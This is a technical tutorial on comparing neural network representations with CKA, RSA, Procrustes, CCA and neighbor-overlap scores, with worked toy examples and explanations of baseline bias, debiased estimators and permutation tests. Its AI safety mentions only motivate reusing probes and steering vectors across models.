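# Separating shared baseline structure from meaningful signal in comparisons of neural network representations

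## What a similarity score between two networks measures

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks organize the same inputs in the same way internally. To measure it, researchers feed one set of inputs to both networks, record the activity inside each, and reduce the two recordings to a single number, usually between 0 and 1. Two networks can score high for reasons that have little to do with what either learned, so it is risky to treat a high score as evidence that they learned the same things, as many papers do.

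A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains units (also called neurons), and each unit outputs one number per input, its activation. Recording the activations at one layer for n inputs gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls this table the network's representation at that layer. Comparing two networks then means comparing a table X, of size n by d_x, with a table Y, of size n by d_y. Matching rows of X and Y belong to the same input, but the columns have no such correspondence, and the widths d_x and d_y may differ.

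Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. To get one row per text, researchers typically take the vector at the last token or average the vectors over all the tokens.

Each row of X is a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a set of weights on the units. The sum of an input's activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far the input lies along the direction. A linear probe is a classifier built on such a direction. The researcher collects inputs with and without some property, such as true and false statements, and fits the weights so that the sum separates the two groups. A steering vector is a direction that the researcher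 adds to the activations while the model runs, to push the model's behavior one way, such as toward refusing a request.

People in AI safety care about similarity scores in good part because they want to reuse probes and steering vectors across models. Building a reliable probe for deception takes labeled examples and a lot of testing, and developers keep replacing their models. If the old and new models share their representations, the old probe might work on the new model after a simple conversion. The same might be true of steering vectors and of the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate directions. A similarity score seems like a quick way to find out in advance. Similarity scores also provide much of the evidence in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on one shared model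 of reality as they grow.

### Why the columns do not match up

Comparing X and Y column by column fails even for two networks of identical design, because nothing in training fixes which unit represents which feature, so the order of the columns is arbitrary. A more serious problem is that one network may represent in a single unit what the other spreads over fifty.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on the same regression task from different random starting weights and plotted each network's most active neurons across the dataset. The two sets of curves looked unrelated. When they allowed linear combinations of neurons, the leading curves matched almost perfectly, apart from a flip of sign.

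Neuroscientists faced a harder form of this problem because a computer model has units, a brain scan has voxels, and nobody knows which units correspond to which voxels. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed replacing the columns with an n-by-n table of the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The tables for a brain region and a model layer have the same shape and labels, so they can be compared without matching voxels to units. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the matrix as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a population of neurons preserves and which it loses.

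Each entry K_ij of the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ, is the inner product of the rows for inputs i and j, computed by multiplying the two rows unit by unit and adding up the results. The entry is large when both inputs drive the same units in the same direction. You can compute distances from these inner products, since the squared distance between i and j equals K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

Standard similarity scores make no use of unit identity, but individual units may matter more than this implies. The network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special in a way that randomly rotated axes are not. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks agree up to a linear map plus a constant shift at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every unit in the earlier layer, then the individual units of that layer must also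 match, up to order and rescaling. The theorem covers exact agreement, and a softer version covers approximate agreement.

### CKA by hand

Take two made-up networks with two units each, and four inputs: the words "cat", "dog", "car" and "truck".

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| dog | (2, −1) | (1, 3) |
| car | (−2, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| truck | (−2, −1) | (−1, −3) |

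In network A, the first unit separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates the smaller member of each kind (cat and car) from the larger (dog and truck). Network B spreads each distinction across both units. Their sum separates animals from vehicles, and their difference groups cat with truck and dog with car, which has no obvious meaning. So the networks share their main distinction, but their second distinctions are unrelated.

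Every column here already averages zero. With real data one subtracts each column's mean first, a step called centering, so that a constant offset in a unit cannot affect the result. The six pairs of inputs then give these inner products and distances:

| Pair | Inner product, A | Inner product, B | Distance, A | Distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| car–truck | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
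| cat–car | −3 | −10 | 4.00 | 6.32 |
| dog–truck | −3 | −10 | 4.00 | 6.32 |
| cat–truck | −5 | −6 | 4.47 | 5.66 |
| dog–car | −5 | −6 | 4.47 | 5.66 |

The inner product of each word with itself is 5 in A and 10 in B.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures the overlap between the two Gram matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a tool for comparing networks. The linear version was not new mathematics: they point out that it equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians had used since the 1970s. Treat each Gram matrix as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For centered X and Y,

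CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The formula mentions only products between units, while the description in words was about pairs of inputs. The two agree because of an identity: multiplying the Gram matrices entry by entry and summing gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other.

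For the four words, the diagonal contributes 4 × 5 × 10 = 200. The six pairs contribute 18 + 18 + 30 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 156, and each appears twice in the matrix, which adds 312. The numerator is 512. The squared entries of A's Gram matrix sum to 272 and those of B's to 1,088, so

CKA = 512 / (√272 × √1,088) = 512 / 544 ≈ 0.94.

That is a very high score for two networks that share only one of two distinctions. Kornblith and colleagues show why by rewriting CKA in terms of principal directions, the directions along which a representation varies most. Each pair of directions, one from each network, contributes its squared overlap times the product of the variances along the two directions. In the example, the animal–vehicle direction holds 80% of the variance in each network. Because the variances are multiplied, this direction gets 94% of the weight, and a complete mismatch in everything else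 lowers the score by only six points.

A linear probe for size is easy to build on network A, where the second unit gives the answer, but impossible to build on network B. In B, the points for cat and car lie exactly opposite each other across the origin, and so do the points for dog and truck, so no straight line can separate the first pair from the second. Applying a linear map to B's activations doesn't make them separable. These four points were invented to produce this result and prove nothing about real models, but they do show that two networks can have a CKA of 0.94 even when a property that is linearly readable in one is not linearly readable in the other.

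Rotating or reflecting either representation, or scaling it uniformly, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes the score. One can replace the inner product with another similarity function (a kernel), such as one that decays with distance, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

### RSA by hand

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, correlates the two dissimilarity matrices. Only the entries above the diagonal count, since the table is symmetric. The common choice is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank:

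RSA(X, Y) = the Spearman correlation between the n(n − 1)/2 distances in X and the matching distances in Y.

In network A, the six distances have ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, from the top of the table down, with tied pairs sharing a rank. In network B, the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 from each rank, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products gives 8. The squared deviations in each list sum to 16, so the RSA score is 8/16 = 0.50.

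The same two networks score 0.94 with CKA and 0.50 with RSA, although *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) observes that both methods in essence compare XXᵀ with YYᵀ. Most of the difference arises because RSA here correlates the ranks of the distances. A Pearson correlation on the raw distances gives 0.94, because both networks have a wide gap between the two short distances and the four long ones, and ranks don't preserve the size of that gap. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends ranks because there is seldom reason to assume that distances in one system grow in proportion to distances in another. Where a model predicts ties, it prefers Kendall's τ_A, which gives 0.27 on the four words. Papers report all three correlations under the name RSA.

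With Euclidean distances, the RSA score does not change when a representation is rotated, reflected, uniformly scaled or shifted by a constant. The score depends on the order of the distances across all pairs, near and far.

### Procrustes, CCA and neighbor overlap

Procrustes similarity works with the points themselves. Find the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y as close as possible to X, and measure what is left over. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the leftover distance into a score:

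Procrustes similarity = 1 − ‖X − YQ‖ / ‖Y‖.

The formula works only for tables of equal width, and its result depends on their overall scale unless they are first rescaled to the same size. The four words score 0.39 without rescaling and 0.37 with it.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in X and a direction in Y along which the inputs' positions have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. In the example, ρ₁ = 1 (animals against vehicles) and ρ₂ = 0, so CCA gives 0.50. Rotating X or Y doesn't change this score, and neither does any other invertible linear map, even one that stretches a low-variance direction until it has the most variance.

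SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, runs CCA on only the highest-variance directions of each representation, keeping enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. It drops the rest on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Here the 99% cutoff keeps both directions, and the score is again 0.50. An 80% cutoff would have kept only the animal–vehicle direction, and the score would have been a perfect 1.

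Researchers have disagreed about whether a score should ignore every invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues wanted it to, which is reasonable because the next layer of a network can undo any such map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues objected that the sizes of directions carry information, since networks trained from different starting points develop similar large directions, and a measure that ignores size cannot detect that similarity. They also proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every representation of full rank. In the four-word example, adding a third unit to each network raises CCA to 1, as long as the new unit's responses are not a linear combination of the first two units' responses.

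To compare similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 15.1% with the best SVCCA variant, and 1.4% with the mean CCA correlation. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure they tried did reasonably well. CKA's results also matched a cruder check on a network eight times deeper than normal. CKA showed more than half of the layers to be very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on successive layers (in effect, linear probes) stopped improving less than halfway up the network.

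Neighbor overlap, or mKNN, drops distances and keeps only the question of who is near whom. For each input, list its k nearest neighbors in X and in Y, and compute

mKNN(X, Y) = the average, over all inputs, of (number of shared neighbors) / k.

Even a large distortion of the overall layout doesn't change the score if the neighbor lists stay the same. In the example, the score is a perfect 1 with k = 1, because cat and dog are nearest to each other in both networks, as are car and truck. With k = 2, the score drops to 0.50.

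| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Four words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.94 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.50 |
| Procrustes similarity | rotation, reflection | 0.39 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | any invertible linear map | 0.50 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | invertible linear maps that keep the same directions above the cutoff | 0.50 |
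| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | anything that preserves nearest neighbors | 1.00 |

### A score needs something to stand against

The numbers in that last column are all correct, but they measure different things, and there is no general ground truth to check them against. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) call this a crucial problem for the field in *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 similarity measures. They work around it with six tests in which the right answer is reasonably clear, such as whether a measure can tell networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random labels. The networks' outputs can't serve as a ground truth either because, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues note, networks can have similar-looking representations but different outputs, or the reverse.

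A CKA of 0.8 between two language models would be high if unrelated models scored 0.1, but if unrelated models also scored 0.8, it would show no similarity beyond what they share. Gröger and colleagues write that a similarity score is "uninterpretable without a baseline".

Suppose we keep network A as it is and randomly reassign B's four rows among the four words, so that B's activations for "truck" may be paired with A's for "cat". Across all 24 possible assignments, the average CKA is 0.49, and eight score 0.94 or higher. A random assignment would therefore produce a score as high as the earlier one a third of the time.

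A procedure like this is a null model, which generates the scores to expect if a particular kind of relationship were absent. The null model has to match the claim being tested. The row-shuffle null randomly re-pairs the rows, which removes any relationship between the networks, so scoring above it shows only that some relationship exists. This is weak evidence that both models have learned the same concept of deception, because two models that merely react to the same words would also score above it.

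Five things can raise a raw similarity score even when two networks share none of the learning people usually have in mind: too few inputs for the width of the layers, searching for the best-matching pair of layers, similarity among the inputs themselves, shared words and word co-occurrence, and a few very large directions.

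## Why unrelated representations score above zero when samples are few

Ordinary CKA between two layers of 4,000 units each, measured on 1,000 inputs, is about 0.8 even when all the activations are independent random numbers. Real comparisons often have similar proportions, because the layers of large language models have thousands of units and researchers often use only about a thousand inputs.

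### Where the 0.8 comes from

CKA measures the overlap between two Gram matrices, and all Gram matrices have a positive diagonal. The entry K_ii is the inner product of input i with itself, which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative.

Suppose every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then K_ii is a sum of d_x squares that average 1, so it is close to d_x. An off-diagonal entry K_ij is a sum of d_x products that are negative as often as positive, so it averages zero and has a typical size of √d_x. With 4,000 units, the diagonal entries are near 4,000 and the others are around 63 in size, which means the activation vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular. This is true in both networks, and the shared pattern raises their CKA score.

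The number of inputs matters because a Gram matrix has n diagonal entries and n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries. With 1,000 inputs, the squared diagonal entries sum to about 1,000 × 4,000², or 16 billion. The squared off-diagonal entries sum to about 1,000,000 × 4,000, or 4 billion. So the diagonal accounts for 80% of the total, which is also the CKA score for two unrelated networks of equal width.

The general formula takes a few more steps. CKA's numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², adds up the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Two unrelated units are never perfectly uncorrelated in a finite sample. After centering, their inner product has mean 0 and variance n − 1. There are d_x·d_y such pairs, so the numerator averages (n − 1)·d_x·d_y. Gröger and colleagues state this for the cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1):

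E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1).

The denominator contains ‖XᵀX‖², which averages (n − 1)·d_x·(n + d_x), and the matching term for Y. Dividing the averages gives

CKA of unrelated data ≈ √( d_x·d_y / ((n + d_x)(n + d_y)) ),

or d/(n + d) when both widths equal d. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the same expression as the limit when n and both widths are large. Normal distributions are not essential. Gröger and colleagues simulated independent data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, and heavy-tailed distributions produced the same pattern.

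### The inflation remains when the networks do share something

It would be convenient if the bias affected only unrelated networks, but it doesn't. Let a fraction f of the units in two networks be exact copies of each other, and let all the other units be independent. With unlimited inputs, CKA would equal f. With n inputs, the same calculation as before gives

CKA ≈ b + (1 − b)·f, where b = d/(n + d).

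| Inputs | Units per network | CKA, nothing shared | CKA, half the units shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

At a fixed number of inputs, widening the networks pushes the CKA score toward 1 for every value of f. A researcher who plots CKA against model size could therefore see a rising curve even if the true similarity stays constant. Gröger and colleagues show analytically that width inflates the score even when the representations share a genuine signal, and they find the same effect in real networks when the number of inputs is fixed.

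Subtracting b removes the offset, but the scores still span a narrower range. Networks that share half their units would then score 0.45 at 100 units and 0.10 at 4,000, although their true similarity is the same. Dividing the result by 1 − b, the range left above the baseline, corrects this. It also magnifies any error in the estimate of b, which can grow fivefold at 4,000 units and about fortyfold at 40,000. Adding inputs restores the range directly. With 100,000 inputs and 4,000 units, ordinary CKA gives 0.52 where the true value is 0.50.

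### Correlated units lower the baseline

Units in a trained network are far from independent. Many of them rise and fall together, so the activations vary along fewer directions than there are units. A common measure of this effective dimension is the participation ratio,

γ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions. If all d directions have equal variance, γ equals d. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, γ is close to 1.

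The effective dimension γ replaces the width d in the formula for unrelated data. With 1,000 inputs, a layer with 4,000 units and an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of 50/1,050, or about 0.05. So 0.8 is a worst case for that width, and baseline CKA rises toward 1 in wider networks only if their effective dimension grows too.

There is also an exact formula for the row-shuffle null, and it holds for any data. Averaged over all possible re-pairings of the inputs, ordinary CKA equals

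√(γ̂_x·γ̂_y) / (n − 1),

where γ̂ is the participation ratio computed from the n recorded inputs. In the earlier example with cat, dog, car and truck, both networks have γ̂ = 1.47. Dividing by 3 gives 0.49, which is the average CKA over the 24 random assignments. (Use the recorded γ̂ only in this formula. It underestimates the true effective dimension when inputs are few, since it can never exceed n − 1. For 4,000 independent units and 1,000 inputs it comes out near 800.)

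Two layers with the same number of units can therefore have different baselines. Anything that changes how variance is spread across directions, such as further training or a different way of averaging over tokens, can raise or lower ordinary CKA even when what the networks share stays the same.

### Debiased CKA

CKA's numerator is an estimate, up to a constant, of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is the average, over randomly drawn pairs of inputs, of the pair's centered inner product in one network times its centered inner product in the other. Chun and colleagues explain that the ordinary estimate is biased because it includes pairs in which both draws are the same input. Such pairs would almost never occur in an unlimited population, but with n inputs they make up 1/n of all pairs.

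Song, Smola and colleagues derived an estimator in 2012 that uses only distinct inputs. Set the diagonals of the uncentered Gram matrices K and L to zero and call the results K° and L°. Then

HSIC_u(K, L) = [ tr(K°L°) + (1ᵀK°1)(1ᵀL°1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·(1ᵀK°L°1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

The first term multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. In the second, 1ᵀK°1 is the sum of all entries of K°. The third multiplies each input's row total in K° by its row total in L°. The second and third terms perform the centering. Centering first and deleting the diagonal afterward would leave some bias, because each column mean is computed from all the inputs, including the ones being compared.

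Debiased CKA puts this estimator in all three places:

debiased CKA = HSIC_u(K, L) / √( HSIC_u(K, K) · HSIC_u(L, L) ).

The debiased score can be negative and needs at least four inputs, exactly as many as the four-word example has. Debiasing lowers the example's score from 0.94 to 0.88 and the average over the 24 random assignments from 0.49 to exactly 0. But individual assignments still range from −0.85 to 1, and eight of the 24 still match or beat the real pairing, so four inputs are too few to be informative even after debiasing.

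The scatter in debiased CKA scores shrinks quickly as the number of inputs, n, grows. For independent Gaussian data with equal variances, the standard deviation of the score is about √2/n at any width, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. Real inputs often come in clusters, such as many sentences on one topic, which can make the scatter much larger.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared one fixed random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The formula gives ordinary CKA values of 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. The score would approach 1 only if both tables grew wider.

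They then compared two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of human brains. MEG measures magnetic fields outside the head. The fMRI comparison used 720 images. The primary visual cortex had about 1,000 voxels per person, while a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had about 110. Ordinary CKA gave high scores, but shuffling the images barely lowered them for fMRI and left them unchanged for MEG. Debiased CKA gave zero for shuffled data and small positive scores for the real fMRI pairing. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual regions best match early network layers and later regions match later layers. It found no match for MEG, possibly only because the signal was too noisy.

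Murphy and colleagues noticed that ordinary CKA gives different scores to shuffled brain data and random numbers of the same shape. They suggest that CKA picks up a general pattern typical of brain responses. The exact formula above points to a simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves γ̂ unchanged, and correlated voxels have a lower γ̂ than independent random numbers. Murphy and colleagues also tried random data with the same mean and spread in each voxel as the brain data, and it behaved like other random data. But that control did not reproduce the correlations between voxels that lower γ̂.

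Kornblith and colleagues recommended debiased CKA in an update of their 2019 paper, but researchers kept publishing results with ordinary CKA. Some recent work on language models does use the correction. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a language model to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 captions, then compared its activations with those of a vision model that saw the images. Debiased CKA was 0.41 when they averaged the language model's activations over the generated text, and 0.18 when they averaged over the prompt. The two averaged representations had the same width but may well have had different effective dimensions, so some of that gap could have been an artifact if they had used ordinary CKA.

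### When the units are a sample too

A brain implant records a few hundred neurons out of millions. Debiased CKA treats these as the entire system, and if the goal is to compare the full populations, its scores are too low. Chun and colleagues derive the size of the error for units with equal variance:

expected debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (γ_x − 1)/d_x) · (1 + (γ_y − 1)/d_y) ),

where d_x and d_y now count the recorded units. The cause is again a coincidence, this time of units. The denominator compares a network with itself, so it includes terms in which a unit meets itself, and these make the denominator too large. Take two identical populations with an effective dimension of 300 and record 200 units from each. The true CKA is 1, and the formula gives 0.40.

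Their corrected estimator also skips every term in which the same unit appears twice. They tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys by splitting the electrodes in one region into two groups, which on average should match perfectly (a score of 1). Both older versions of CKA fell well short of 1 and varied with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, it gave scores of about 0.6 for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and about 0.3 for IT, an area late in the visual pathway.

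Murphy and colleagues took the zero scores in the random-matrix test to mean that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this is true only when the real similarity is zero, because the error is proportional to the real similarity.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, asked what happens to ordinary CKA when inputs and units grow together in a fixed ratio. In an informal derivation they find that it approaches

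true CKA / √( (1 + γ_x/d_x)(1 + γ_y/d_y) ).

The error vanishes with enough data if the variance stays concentrated in a limited number of directions, but no amount of data removes it if the effective dimension grows as fast as the number of units.

Their most extreme example is the pair of independent Gaussian tables that opened this discussion, but they count its true CKA as 1. They treat the units as samples from two infinite populations, in both of which every input resembles only itself. The two populations therefore have the same Gram matrix and are perfectly similar, so a score of 0.8 is too low. If we treat the recorded units as the whole system, we are estimating a different quantity. The true CKA is then 0, and the same score is too high.

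In comparisons between language models, the recorded units are normally the whole system, because researchers can read out every unit of a layer and a probe or steering vector acts on those particular units. Debiased CKA is therefore the appropriate correction. Correcting for missing units matters for brain recordings, or when someone keeps a random subset of units to save memory.

Even the best of these estimators has some bias, since a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong and colleagues prove that when units are sampled, no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in every case. In their example, every unit of one network follows the same response curve. Each unit of the other network follows that curve with probability p and an unrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1), which is not a polynomial in p. But the average of any estimator based on a finite number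 of sampled units is a polynomial in p, so it cannot equal the true CKA over a whole range of p. The same argument rules out an unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance, which equals 2 − 2√p in this example.

They propose working with a distance in place of a ratio:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L).

The centered kernel distance (CKD) contains no division, so its square has an unbiased estimator. When CKD is not close to zero, the variance of that estimator shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n + 1/d_x + 1/d_y, and the complexity of the inputs does not slow this rate. It helps to sample about as many units as inputs, because the scarcer of the two limits the accuracy. However, CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations, so doubling every activation in one network changes the distance. It also has no fixed maximum to compare a value with. Xiong and colleagues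 present CKD as a measure whose errors they can calculate, not as a better measure than CKA.

### Neighbor overlap, Procrustes and RSA

Neighbor overlap has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbors in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, that is 0.01, regardless of the networks' widths. But the baseline can be large with few inputs. In the four-word example with k = 2, it is 0.67, so the score of 0.50 was below chance. Scores from samples of different sizes are also hard to compare, because ten neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000.

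Procrustes similarity depends on width. When inputs far outnumber units, rotation barely reduces the distance between two unrelated tables of equal size. That distance stays at about √2 times the size of one table, so the score is about 1 − √2, or −0.41. When units far outnumber inputs, the rows of each table are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so some rotation aligns the two sets of rows almost exactly and the score approaches 1. Width affects CCA even more. Its score reaches exactly 1 when the layers are wide enough, as it did with a third unit in the four-word example.

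RSA avoids the diagonal problem because it uses only distances between different inputs and because a correlation subtracts the mean of each list. Its average over all re-pairings is exactly zero at any width, but a particular score can still be due to chance. On the four words, half of the 24 re-pairings score at least the observed 0.50.

The bias that neuroscientists worry about in RSA comes from measurement noise. Let the recorded pattern for input i be its true pattern m_i plus random noise with variance σ² in each of d channels. The squared distance between two recorded patterns then averages

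‖m_i − m_j‖² + 2dσ²,

so even two inputs with identical true patterns seem to lie apart. If the extra term is the same for every pair, it doesn't change the order of the distances on average. But noise can differ between inputs, and inputs recorded close together in time may share some of it. The error then varies from pair to pair and can look like real structure.

Cross-validated distances remove this error by using two recordings. The estimate is the inner product of the difference between the patterns for i and j in the first recording and the same difference in the second. If the noise is independent between recordings, it cancels on average and leaves ‖m_i − m_j‖². An individual estimate can be negative when the true distance is small. Gröger and colleagues list a version of RSA that uses these distances (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2021) among the methods that correct for bias.

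Xiong and colleagues use the same idea for CKD, and their results carry over to a form of RSA based on squared distances. If noise is correlated across neurons, recording more neurons or showing more images does not remove the bias, which can make two systems look more or less similar than they are. Showing each image twice is enough to eliminate it, provided the estimator never multiplies two responses from the same presentation.

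A language model that reads a fixed text normally produces the same activations every time, so cross-validation has no random variation to correct for. It matters when the activations vary randomly, for instance when researchers average them over text the model generates by random sampling.

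## Permutation tests and the search over layers

Debiased CKA uses a formula derived only for CKA, but a permutation test works for any score because it measures the baseline directly, by applying the row-shuffle null to the data. Four words have only 24 re-pairings, but 1,000 inputs have too many to try them all, so researchers draw a random sample of re-pairings.

### The row-shuffle test

Gröger and colleagues use this procedure:

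1. Compute the score s between X and Y with the true pairing.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order, leave X alone, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K null scores.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).

If the two networks' responses were unrelated, the true pairing would be one more random pairing, and s would be equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. The probability that p ≤ 0.05 would then be at most 5%. The 1 in the numerator counts the true pairing. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

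With K shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/(K + 1), or 0.001 for 999 shuffles. On their project page, Gröger and colleagues suggest 200 shuffles for screening many comparisons and 1,000 to 10,000 for main results. Shuffling is fast for CKA, RSA and neighbor overlap because each shuffle only relabels a table that has already been computed. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old consumer graphics card. Procrustes similarity and CCA take longer because every shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

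In RSA, a permutation test must shuffle each row of the dissimilarity matrix together with its matching column. Ecologists have long used this test, which they call the Mantel test, and the textbook chapter *Mantel Test* notes that this shuffle is equivalent to shuffling the rows of the original data. Shuffling the distances one by one would be wrong because they are not independent. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* explains that each response pattern helps determine all the distances in its row.

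For the four words, half of the re-pairings reach the observed RSA score of 0.50, so p = 0.50. Shuffling the six distances separately would give p = 0.21, because 19 of the 90 distinct arrangements reach 0.50. The error grows with the number of inputs. 1,000 inputs have 499,500 distances, and treating these as separate observations would make a trivial correlation look highly significant.

Very small samples allow too few re-pairings for a useful test. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven stimuli, because six can be ordered in only 720 ways, but their software requires at least 20 stimuli.

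### Turning the test into a score

A p-value measures the evidence for a relationship, not its size. To get a size, Gröger and colleagues find a threshold τ near the top of the null distribution. They sort all K + 1 scores, including s, and take the one at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

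Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.84 and the threshold is 0.81. The calibrated score is 0.03/0.19, or about 0.16, so the high raw score is only 16% of the way from the threshold to perfect similarity. A raw score of 0.80 would give a calibrated score of zero because it is below the threshold.

A calibrated score of zero can mean that the networks are unrelated, or that their relationship is too weak to detect with these inputs. A τ close to 1 magnifies errors, as a high baseline does, which can be fixed by using more inputs or fewer dimensions. Setting negative scores to zero also biases averages. About 5% of unrelated pairs exceed the threshold by chance, and no negative scores offset them, so a large group of unrelated pairs averages slightly above zero.

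Subtracting the mean null score avoids that last problem, and Gröger and colleagues found that it also removes the baseline. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the null scores worked less well, because null distributions can be skewed. The result also rises with sample size even when the similarity stays the same, because the null scores vary less as inputs are added.

Gröger and colleagues checked the method on the simulated data described earlier, using 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level. When the two tables were independent, the test wrongly reported similarity at most 5% of the time in every configuration. To measure the test's power, they added a shared signal and varied its strength relative to the noise. The detection rate rose quickly with signal strength for linear CKA, CKA with a Gaussian kernel, RSA and neighbor overlap. A signal spread over five or ten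 directions could be detected under more noise than a signal in one direction. When the noise was strong enough to hide the signal completely, raw scores were still about 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. For CKA, calibration gave almost the same values as debiasing.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 1,024 scores will be above average, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

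Gröger and colleagues put a limit on this effect. Suppose the chance scores have mean μ and scatter σ, with an upper tail no heavier than that of a normal distribution. The probability that a given pair exceeds μ by t or more is then at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that any of M pairs does so is at most M times as large. That bound is uninformative until t reaches σ√(2 log M), after which it drops very fast, so the maximum rarely gets much higher. The result is

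expected maximum ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M).

The proof only adds up probabilities, so it holds even when the scores depend on one another. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is about 3.2σ above the mean for 1,024 pairs and 4.0σ for 16,384 pairs, the number of layer pairs between two 128-layer models. Neighboring layers of a real network tend to have similar activations, so the effective number of pairs is smaller.

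The search matters more when σ is larger. Debiased CKA on 1,000 independent inputs has a σ of about 0.0014, so searching 1,024 pairs adds less than 0.005 to the maximum. With 50 inputs, the same search could add about 0.09. Ordinary CKA's baseline rises with a layer's effective dimension, so taking the maximum also favors the pair with the highest baseline, whether or not those layers share any content.

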